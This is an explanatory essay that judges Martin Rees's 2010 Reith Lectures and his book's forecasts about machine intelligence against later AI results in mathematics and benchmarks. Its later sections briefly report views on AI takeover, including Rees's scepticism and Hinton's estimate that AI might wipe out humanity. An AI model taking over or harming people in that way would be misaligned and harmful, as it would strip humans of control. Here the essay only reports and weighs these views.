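# Martin Rees's 2010 Reith Lectures and From Here to Infinity: forecasts about machine intelligence

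## The lectures, the book and how to judge their forecasts

In 2010 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave *Scientific Horizons*, a series of four BBC radio lectures on science and society. He expanded them into a short book, *From Here to Infinity*, which came out in Britain in 2011 and in the United States in 2012. Both are mostly about climate, energy, research funding and the public duties of scientists. Rees also forecast that science may need machines to get past the limits of the human brain, that machines may surpass human intellect, and that humans will have post-human successors, either descended from people or made by them.

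The Reith Lectures are an annual BBC series named after John Reith, the corporation's first director-general. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series in 1948, and each year the BBC invites one prominent figure to speak to a general audience on a question of the day. In *Reflections on key books*, Rees attributed his invitation mainly to timing. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which turned 350 in 2010, and the BBC had declared a "year of science".

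### Martin Rees

Rees, born in York in 1942, is a cosmologist who has spent most of his career at Cambridge. He was among the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. He was President of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010 and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2004 to 2012, and he has sat in the House of Lords since 2005. He also held the honorary post of Astronomer Royal from 1995 until his retirement in 2025. The British government's notice *Astronomer Royal* (2025) named Michele Dougherty as his successor.

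Outside astronomy, Rees is best known for warning in *Our Final Century* (2003), which the American publisher retitled *Our Final Hour*, that humanity's collective pressure on the environment and the power that new technology gives to small groups make this century unusually dangerous. In the book's most famous sentence, quoted by Yetman (2026) in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". So by 2010 he was already known as a forecaster, chiefly of disasters.

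### The four lectures

The BBC recorded the lectures before live audiences in May 2010, and Radio 4 broadcast them on four Tuesday mornings in June. The first, *The Scientific Citizen*, aired on 1 June. According to the Royal Society's *2010 Reith Lectures* (2010), Rees used it to call on scientists to do more to help people understand science and how it affects their lives.

The second lecture, recorded at the National Museum in Cardiff on 13 May, aired on 8 June. The BBC's *Surviving the Century* describes a talk about climate change, population and food, in which Rees called for clean energy and warned that fanatics could turn new technologies against everyone else. The blogger telescoper (2010), who was in the audience, wrote in *A Reith Lecture* that Rees seemed optimistic about what science could solve but somewhat pessimistic about whether politics would allow it.

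The third lecture, from the Royal Society, came on 15 June. According to the BBC's *What We'll Never Know*, its theme is that some things will always be beyond human understanding, while others that nobody has yet imagined will one day come within reach. Rees ended the series on 22 June at the Open University in Milton Keynes. According to the BBC's summary of that talk, reproduced in Global Player's *The Runaway World* (2010), the internet and other technologies have transformed daily life, Britain must pay for research or fall behind China and its neighbours, and people should plan as far ahead as the builders of Ely Cathedral did. The Royal Society added that Rees warned of the dangers of unrestrained technology.

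The third lecture is the most relevant to minds because it is about what a human brain can grasp. The fourth comes closest to machines because it discusses technology that people fail to restrain, and its appeal to the long term raises the question of who or what comes after us. But machine intelligence was a small part of the series. It is absent from the BBC's and the Royal Society's summaries of all four talks. It is also absent from the BBC's advance announcement, *Professor Martin Rees, President of the Royal Society*, which described lectures on science as a common culture, the limits of understanding, and "scenarios, some optimistic, some less so" for a crowded planet. Damazer (2010), writing as controller of Radio 4 in *Reith Lectures 2010*, hoped that the lectures would make public debate about science more sophisticated, and singled out the third as "different" because it dealt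 with cosmology and the limits of physics.

Rees planned to treat these questions at greater length than in *From Here to Infinity* in another book, *What We Still Don't Know*, which grew loosely out of a 2004 television series. He described the long-delayed book in *Reflections on key books*, where he said it would cover possible limits that human brains set to science, as well as post-human evolution, "organic or inorganic". He expected it in 2012, but it has still not appeared.

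### From lectures to book

Profile Books published the British edition on 28 April 2011 with the subtitle *Scientific Horizons*. It has an introduction, four chapters that each correspond to a lecture, and a conclusion. Rees told *Physics Today* in *Questions and answers with Martin Rees* (Matthews, 2012) that the book kept the lectures' basic structure but was more than twice as long. He restored material he had cut from his first drafts to fit the BBC's time limit, and expanded the text in response to what radio listeners had sent him. He "substantially altered" the book again to suit American readers for the US edition, which Norton published in June 2012 as *A Vision for the Future of Science*.

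The date of a forecast depends on where it appears. A sentence in the book may not have been in the broadcasts, and a sentence in the Norton edition may date from a year after the Profile edition. Rees also returned to the same subjects in later work, including *On the Future* (2018). Machine learning had advanced a lot by then, so a remark from 2018 is poor evidence of what Rees foresaw in 2010.

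The warmest reviews came from fellow astronomers. Pasachoff, in a review titled *From Here to Infinity*, called Rees "arguably the smartest" of living people and recommended the book without reservation. Primack (2012), in a review with the same title, judged the book the best brief summary of Rees's views on science. But Primack, who had written two papers with Rees, found only "vision fragments" scattered through the chapters, and no unified vision for the future of science. This complaint is partly about the American subtitle, which has "vision" in place of the British "horizons", but "fragments" is also a fair description of the forecasts about machines.

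Reviewers outside astronomy were less enthusiastic. The Kirkus reviewer credited Rees with shrewd insights but preferred *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by the physicist David Deutsch. The New York Journal of Books reviewer complained that Rees oversimplified the problems of population, food and energy and never explained who would pay to solve them. The harshest critic was Hans Wentworth, whose review is in the KRAB Archive. He found the prose "pedestrian" and many of the observations platitudes, and reported falling asleep over the book, though he admitted he was already short of sleep. Neither the admirers nor the critics mentioned machine intelligence, which evidently did not strike reviewers in 2012 as one of the book's subjects.

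### Rees on bad forecasts

Rees did not claim to be good at prediction. He joked in the book that people sometimes mistake him for an astrologer, but that he casts no horoscopes and has "no crystal balls". He gave two examples of poor forecasts by experts, which Wentworth quotes. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine in 1933, twelve years before the first nuclear bomb exploded. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is said to have seen a world market for "maybe five computers", though the line may well be apocryphal.

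In both examples, a man who knew the field well expected too little of it. Rees's other cases are also underestimates. He noted that few people at first saw how much the integrated circuit of 1958 or the discovery of DNA's double helix would change. Pasachoff mentions that Rees also cited Alexander Graham Bell's hope that every American town would some day have a telephone. The sample is lopsided, because many other forecasts expected too much, such as the 1950s promise of nuclear electricity too cheap to meter. Rees's list is therefore a reason to distrust confident denials, but not a reason to believe any particular bold claim.

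Another of Rees's observations, which Primack reports, is more helpful for judging when forecasts work. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can be sure the day before whether clouds will hide it. The Moon landings succeeded because engineers already understood celestial mechanics and rocketry. The "war on cancer" went much less well because researchers were still discovering the science they needed. In 2010, machine intelligence looked far more like the cancer problem, since nobody had a theory of intelligence from which to calculate an arrival date. By Rees's own reasoning, any year he named would have been a guess.

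### Direction, date and measure

Rutherford and Watson at least made claims that could turn out false, unlike many forecasters. A few questions help to tell the two kinds of forecast apart. Does the forecast give a direction, meaning what will appear, vanish, rise or fall? Does it give a date by which this will have happened? Does it include a measure, meaning an observation that believers and doubters would both accept as settling the matter? Taking these together, could any event show the forecast wrong?

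The forecast "machines will one day outthink us" (an invented example, not a quotation from Rees) gives a direction but no date and no measure of outthinking. If machines have not outthought us by 2050, a believer can say that the day has not come yet, and can say the same in 2150. Without a measure, one reader may think a chess computer has already fulfilled the forecast while another holds out for a machine that writes great novels, and both readings fit the wording.

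For comparison, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stakes at $20,000 for charity and agreed detailed conditions for the contest. If a machine passes under those conditions by the deadline, Kapor is wrong; otherwise, Kurzweil is wrong. Many people think the Turing test is a poor gauge of intelligence, but their objection is to what the result would mean, and they could still agree on who won. Because the terms are precise, other people can also estimate the odds. Barnett (2020) posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have put the machine's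 chance at 85%.

When no single test seems adequate, a list of tasks can be used instead. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Elon Musk a bet on his expectations for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. One task was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a program can verify. Other experts joined and the pot grew to $500,000, but Musk did not respond.

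Rees has made a forecast of this stricter kind about biology. On the website Long Bets he wagered that a single instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. The bet specified a direction, a date and a measure, but it was hard to settle because the measure depended on the cause of the casualties as well as their number. Covid-19 far exceeded the threshold, but the wording excluded natural pandemics, and nobody could show whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. In *Wagering on catastrophe*, an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) conceded that they might never settle it. In December 2024, with payment now due at the end of the year,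 the writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay and thought that would be the wrong result. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) replied that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a fixed deadline, whatever scientists may learn afterwards.

The fifty-fifty odds in *Our Final Century* have a similar weakness. They have a fixed date, the end of the century, but the outcome changes in retellings. Rees wrote of the survival of "our present civilisation", Primack of a century without a "disastrous setback", and Yetman's headline gives humanity's odds of surviving. A war that destroyed most cities and left a billion people alive would count as the bad outcome in Rees's and Primack's versions but not in Yetman's.

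Hedged wording is harder still to score. The BBC called the third lecture *What We'll Never Know*, but in his own list Rees gave the title as "What We May Never Know". "May" is more honest, but it makes a forecast nearly impossible to refute because it allows for either outcome. Forecasts with probabilities attached can be checked, provided there are enough of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) applies this method to AI. For each of five fields, including mathematics and game play, its author named an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance, then scored all ten in August. If AI manages most of the easier tasks and few of the harder ones, the odds were sensible, although ten forecasts are too few to prove much.

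An undated forecast can still be true, and a date would often be falsely precise for events that might be centuries away. Evidence can also count for or against an undated forecast, by showing whether events are moving in the direction the forecaster named or whether the forecaster's reasons were good. But forecasters who give no date risk less than Kapor did, and deserve less credit if events go the way they predicted.

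## Forecast one: science may need help from machines

Rees thought science might come to need machines because he doubted that human brains could complete it alone. He explained this doubt in an article for the London *Times* in May 2010, just before the lectures aired. Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human comprehension?* reprints part of the article. His *New Statesman* essay that December, *In the beginning* (Rees, 2010), returns to the subject and adds the role of computers. Neither text is a transcript of the lectures.

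### The limits of the human brain

Rees's argument starts from evolution. Human brains have hardly changed since our ancestors roamed the African savannah, where nobody needed to understand atoms or galaxies. He found it remarkable that such brains can make sense of either, and he saw no guarantee that they would keep succeeding. Just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee, he wrote in the *Times*, "a unified theory of physics, or a full understanding of consciousness" might be beyond us.

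In December he guessed that the study of very complex systems, above all our own brains, would reach the limits first. Astronomers can speak confidently about galaxies billions of light years away while common diseases still baffle doctors, because living things have far more layers of structure than stars do. Rees also thought physicists might never understand the basic nature of space and time, since the mathematics may be too hard.

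Rees's argument falls well short of a proof, and he did not offer it as one. The savannah premise also supports the opposite view, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering have coped with quantum theory. What they evolved for is therefore a poor guide to what they can learn. In the same *Times* passage, Rees called self-awareness and language "a qualitative leap" that led to science. If chimpanzees never made that leap, their failure to understand something is weak evidence that we will fail too. The argument does show that a limit is possible, and that we might not notice it if we reached it.

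When Rees made the same point to the *Sunday Times* in June 2010, a blogger at the RSA, a British society that promotes social reform, thought it resembled an idea of Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that people can know things only as they appear to human minds, never as they are in themselves. Rees's limit is less absolute than Kant's because it comes from the human brain, and a better brain could get past it.

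### Deep Blue and the virtual universe

"Computers will help," Rees wrote in the December essay. He thought future discoveries might come from brute force, meaning fast calculation over many possibilities, instead of insight. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, examining up to about 200 million positions a second. It scored each resulting position and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Rees attributed its victory to processing speed.

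He also mentioned the "virtual universe" that astrophysicists create in a computer. They enter the known laws of physics and a starting state, and the program calculates step by step how galaxies evolve, or how the Moon formed when another planet struck the young Earth. The program helps by working out the consequences of those laws, whereas Deep Blue searched many options for a winner.

"Computers will help" could mean that machines will do calculations that people could do in principle but would never have time for. It could also mean that machines will find things people could not find, or understand things people cannot. The first was already true by 2010, as the virtual universe shows. But Rees's limit is on understanding, and neither of his examples involves a machine that understands anything.

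He was also cautious about how far machines would get. In December 2010 he suggested that a sufficiently complex object, whether a brain or a computer, might never fully understand itself. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in November 2011, he warned that some concepts may defeat even computer-aided brains, according to the synopsis in the University of Oxford's *The Limits of Science*. He therefore forecast that machines would take science further, perhaps without ever making the deepest truths clear to us. In 2012 he told Matthews that he looked to successors more intelligent than humans to grasp those truths.

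### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered quantum computing, rejected the whole idea of a ceiling in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In a passage that the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces, Deutsch quoted Rees's chimpanzee comparison and replied: "But that cannot be so." If human brains lack only speed and memory, he argued, computers can supply both, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees meant some other lack that no tool could make good, then he was claiming that part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach. Deutsch compared this to believing in magic, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*

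The objection rests on a basic result of computer science, that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold. In Fourmilab's summary of the book, the human mind made a "leap to universality" when it became able to invent explanations, test them, and pass them on in speech and writing. Rees had described the same leap in the *Times*, but Deutsch drew the opposite conclusion from it.

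The *Scientific American* column agreed with Rees, arguing that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Commenters on the LessWrong post objected more precisely that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. One imagined using an endless notebook to work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write out. After following every rule correctly, the commenter would still have no feeling for the answer.

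Rees gave much the same reply in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, a 2017 essay for *Aeon* that the website *Confluence* republished. He accepted Deutsch's point that any process is computable in principle, but denied that computing a thing amounts to "an insightful comprehension of it". His example was the Mandelbrot set. The test for whether a number c belongs to the set starts with zero, squares it and adds c, then does the same to each result. If the results never grow without limit, c is in the set. The rule takes a few lines of code, but it produces an endlessly intricate shape that nobody could picture from the rule alone.

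The point is stronger than the example of the Mandelbrot set. Nobody can picture the whole set, but mathematicians understand a good deal about it and have proved, for instance, that it is all in one piece. Rees had put the distinction better in December 2010, before Deutsch's book came out, using the example of migrating birds. Birds obey the equations of quantum physics, as everything does, but solving those equations for a bird would not give biologists the kind of explanation they want.

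The disagreement depends on what counts as understanding. If people understand a result when they can check every step and use it, with help from computers, Deutsch is right. If one person has to grasp the main idea, then our finite brains may limit what we can understand. This was hard to test in 2010 because computers then produced few results that experts could check but not follow, though they now produce more.

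### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they read:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth under these equations always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or blowup.

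On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that begins at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, and it spins ever faster as it shrinks, although its total energy stays finite. The difficulty is easier to see with f alone on one side of the equation:

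f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

Near the singularity the terms on the right become enormous. They have to cancel so precisely that the force left over is still smooth.

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first proved blowup in the Euler equations, an easier problem that leaves out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached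 the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the start.

Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. A program can verify every step of such a proof, down to the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory check theProof by hand, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but it has too many steps for that to be practical.

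According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents drew much of their strategy from work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computer simulations, but these two had developed a method that needed no computer. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blew up. The prize problem required the force driving the flow to be smooth, which theirs was not, and the agents closed that gap. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

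Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI to develop the same method. They released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's use of its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, though it could not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models.

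People can follow the general plan of these proofs. Buckmaster explained the key ideas of the Euler proof by telephone to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and Tao (2026) summarised the approach in a short post. Each round of the construction adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to the existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple until it dominates, and then the next round begins. OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the company's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method.

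The details are harder to follow, but here, at least, the obstacle was bad exposition rather than the limits of the human brain. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version of his own team's Euler proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". The computer had checked it, but the English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American, so the two men worked through it step by step and rewrote it. By 20 November they and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof of a stronger theorem, in which the Euler equations blow up with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's new results by how "digested" they were and put this one first.

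The case also complicates the claim that machines speed up science. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Weather forecasters and engineers did not need the answer, since they already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the ideas they hoped to develop while solving it. If a machine supplies the answer and nobody works to understand the proof, the field may miss some of those ideas.

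### The Riemann hypothesis and other results

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. This was a much harder case for human readers. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below any point can differ from a standard estimate.

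The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain them. Volunteers checked it within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. They certified it as correct and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

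Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So for now mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why, which is close to what Rees meant by computing without comprehension. But by Alpöge's own account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

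Other results from the same months show how broad the progress has been. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on mathematics problems, then withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Torres, the release held 377 results, most from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge provided months of guidance. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of certain objects in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided its agents (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

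Outside mathematics, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research AI can do. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. People could do these tasks, so the results are evidence that machines speed up research, at least in AI, but have no bearing on whether machines can discover what people could not.

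The proofs are better evidence for that stronger claim, though "could not" is hard to establish. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", and he and Córdoba might well have solved Navier–Stokes in time. The Riemann hypothesis is a more convincing example because it had gone unsolved for 167 years.

### Was it brute force?

Buckmaster called the news about Navier–Stokes "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). The comparison fits the blow to human pride better than it fits the method.

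Deep Blue could play chess well by examining huge numbers of positions because each turn offers only a few dozen moves. That approach fails when there are too many possibilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives two examples in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and an average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaFold learned from examples which options were plausible and searched only among those. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years, then predicted about 200 million more in a year.

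A rough calculation shows that the same must be true of the Navier–Stokes agents. They generated about 130 billion tokens (words and word fragments), or a little over 10¹¹. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different 100-word passages. Blind search would therefore have failed. The model had to have a good sense of which steps were worth trying, which we would call intuition in a mathematician.

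Still, the effort used a lot of computing power, with 10,000 agents working in parallel at a cost that Bubeck estimates at several million dollars. Rees was right that computing power would matter, but he contrasted it with insight, and these systems combine it with something that serves many of the same purposes as insight. He came closer in a later essay for Prospect, where he wrote that a machine that found the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor would be acting as if it had both insight and imagination, at least in its own narrow field.

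Rees's guess about complex systems also helps explain why mathematics came first. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast space of possibilities, plenty of data or a simulator, and a clear goal. Mathematics now has such a goal, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Nobody has a comparable test for an explanation of consciousness. So far, machines have made their most dramatic progress outside the area where Rees expected human understanding to fail first.

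### Answers to human questions

People posed all of these problems. Riemann wrote his down in 1859, and a university student can learn what it means. The chimpanzee is worse off than a mathematician who cannot find a proof, because it does not know that there is a question about relativity to ask. A machine's answer to a question posed by people can therefore show that machines find what people had not, but people can clearly understand the question.

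We could still understand a question but not its proof, and the Riemann proof is the best candidate so far. But it is weak evidence of a limit, because the first proof may be clumsy and a much shorter one may exist. The Euler proof was unreadable in August, but by November it had a readable, stronger successor. If mathematicians can condense the Riemann proof into a readable one, it was never beyond human brains. If they are still failing in fifty years, Rees's supporters can call that a limit, and Deutsch's can answer that nobody has found the right explanation yet. The forecast that some truths "might elude us" is hard to test because it gives no date or measure.

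Questions that machines come up with would be a better test. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and in the same interview, before the autumn's proofs, he said that AI could not yet come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a machine did, and other machines built useful work on the answer, but no expert could see the point of the question even after years of explanation. Those experts would be much nearer to the position of Rees's chimpanzee.

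## Forecast two: machines may surpass human intellect

Rees expected machines to overtake the human intellect eventually, but reliable quotations of him saying so in the lectures or the book are hard to find. His earliest detailed statement on the subject is in a 2013 interview, three years after the lectures, so the timescales below come from his later work.

He had made similar, briefer remarks before then. In a 2007 comment for a San Francisco conference on the singularity, reproduced in *A Post-Human Future* (2008), he suggested that there might be future beings, possibly silicon-based, that could surpass people "in some respects". His *New Statesman* essay of December 2010 also allowed for silicon-based successors, but gave no date by which machines might outthink us. After the book came out, the website io9 published an article that listed advanced AI among the dangers and asked him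 which technology worried him most. He answered that it was too early to pick one.

### The 2013 interview

The University of Cambridge put the same questions to Rees, to Daniel Wolpert, an engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, and to Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots. The interview appeared in July 2013 as *Will robots take over the world?*

Asked how soon machine intelligence would outstrip ours, Rees called the advances so far "patchy". Cheap calculators had beaten people at arithmetic for thirty years, Deep Blue had won at chess, and IBM's Watson had won a television quiz. But no robot could yet handle the pieces on a real chessboard as "cleverly" as a child. He thought that "later this century" more advanced robots might deal with their surroundings and with people as adeptly as we do. He expected robots with "superhuman intellect" later, "within a few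 centuries".

He also counted himself among those who "don't buy the idea of a singularity by mid-century". The singularity is the supposed point at which progress in machine design escapes human control. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, who took the other side of Kapor's bet on the Turing test. The argument is that once machines are better than people at designing machines, each generation can build a more capable one in less time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which stays below four years however many generations there are. If each generation instead takes as long as the last, because the easy improvements have run out, progress continues without accelerating. Believers and doubters mostly disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

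Wolpert was more definite than Rees. He said machines had already outstripped people "in a limited sense", since they could navigate, remember and search far better. But none could identify objects or speech as reliably and flexibly as a person, and he thought real intelligence required those abilities. By real intelligence he meant reasoning creatively and inventing new problems. He considered it "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within fifty years, or by about 2063. Even so, he thought it reasonable to worry about a time when robots outstrip us and design their own successors.

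In Richardson's view, there is no objective human intelligence to surpass, only the measures that a culture adopts, so the date when machines overtake us depends on the measure we choose. Each generation picks some quality as uniquely human, then a machine acquires it and many people despair. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "superhuman", but people can still answer the question if they agree on a measure in advance and stick to it, as Kapor and Kurzweil did, even if the measure is only a convention.

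### Decades or centuries

Rees's timescale became vaguer over the next few years. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, a 2015 essay on machines that think for the website Edge, he wrote that people disagree about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He argued that almost everyone expects machines to overtake people in a growing number of abilities, and that the cautious, among whom he placed himself, expect this to take centuries rather than decades. But in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, a lecture that *Prospect* published that December, he allowed that human-level AI might take either decades or centuries. He repeated this in about 2017 in *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*, a speech at the Science Museum, after a DeepMind program had beaten the world champion at Go. Human-level AI is a lower bar than superhuman intellect, so the statements are compatible, but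 the later ones leave much more room for an early arrival.

Rees was confident about the direction because he thought chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of a "wet" brain, perhaps to about what we already have, while "no such limits" apply to silicon. The claim about silicon is too strong, since heat and the speed of light also constrain computers, though these limits are probably much further off. His argument is a good reason to think that machines could in principle surpass brains, but it doesn't support a timescale of either centuries or decades. Rees doesn't explain in any of these texts how he arrived at either figure.

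In *On the Future by Rees*, the economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint about Rees's 2018 book *On the Future*, objecting that Rees raced through dozens of topics and gave opinions without detailed arguments. One was that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. Hanson expected a good deal of resonance, because at each step people would have reason to adopt the changes that best fit the minds and institutions they already had.

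According to *TL;DR Shorts*, Kundu's summary of a short video interview, by November 2024 Rees thought the hype about AI was exaggerated and wanted people to worry more about systems going wrong than about a superintelligence taking over. In a later Keen On America podcast, undated but recorded after Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Rees was "very skeptical" of AI takeover. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and of failures in the networks that run electricity grids and the internet. He thought society could collapse within two or three days of such a network failure.

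This is a smaller reversal than it looks, because Rees already worried about dependence on networks in 2013, and a machine could surpass us without taking over. But his emphasis had changed, and it set him apart from Hinton, whose research did much to make modern AI possible. Hinton had told Keen On America a day earlier that superintelligence would arrive within five to twenty years. He put the chance that AI would wipe us out at 10–20%, but said that such a number means "nobody's got a clue".

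### Exams and office work

Rees was right about the direction. Since 2013, machines have surpassed people at one intellectual task after another, including the recognition of speech and objects, which Wolpert thought out of reach at the time. Rees's timescale, "within a few centuries", is harder to judge, because it would be literally true if superhuman intellect arrived next year and could not be proved false before about 2300. Together with his doubts about the singularity, it suggests that he did not expect such machines soon. But superhuman machines in 2040 would not strictly refute him, because he ruled out only a singularity by mid-century, and machines might surpass us without starting a runaway process.

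AI systems' exam scores have risen very fast. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, screened to exclude any that the leading models could already answer. The paper that introduced it (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. The screening made the first scores artificially low, and tools help, but neither comes close to explaining a ninefold rise in under two years. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV.

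Most intellectual work is less well defined than an exam question, which has a known answer and which someone else has already judged worth asking. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

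Epoch AI also found that exam results can be a poor guide to how well a model does office work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points below Fable. One small organisation's tasks cannot represent all intellectual work, and many educated people would also fall short of its standard. Still, a superhuman intellect should not fail every task that a research group's ordinary staff can do. By this measure, machines had not surpassed human intellect in general by late 2026.

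Richardson might say, with some truth, that people have moved to a new measure now that machines do well on the old one. Humanity's Last Exam already has a refined version, and nobody in 2013 proposed Epoch's office tasks as the test. But the new measure is closer to what Rees and Wolpert meant. Wolpert asked for machines that reason creatively and invent new problems. The proofs of autumn 2026 go a long way towards creative reasoning, 37 years before his date, but machines are still weak at inventing new problems.

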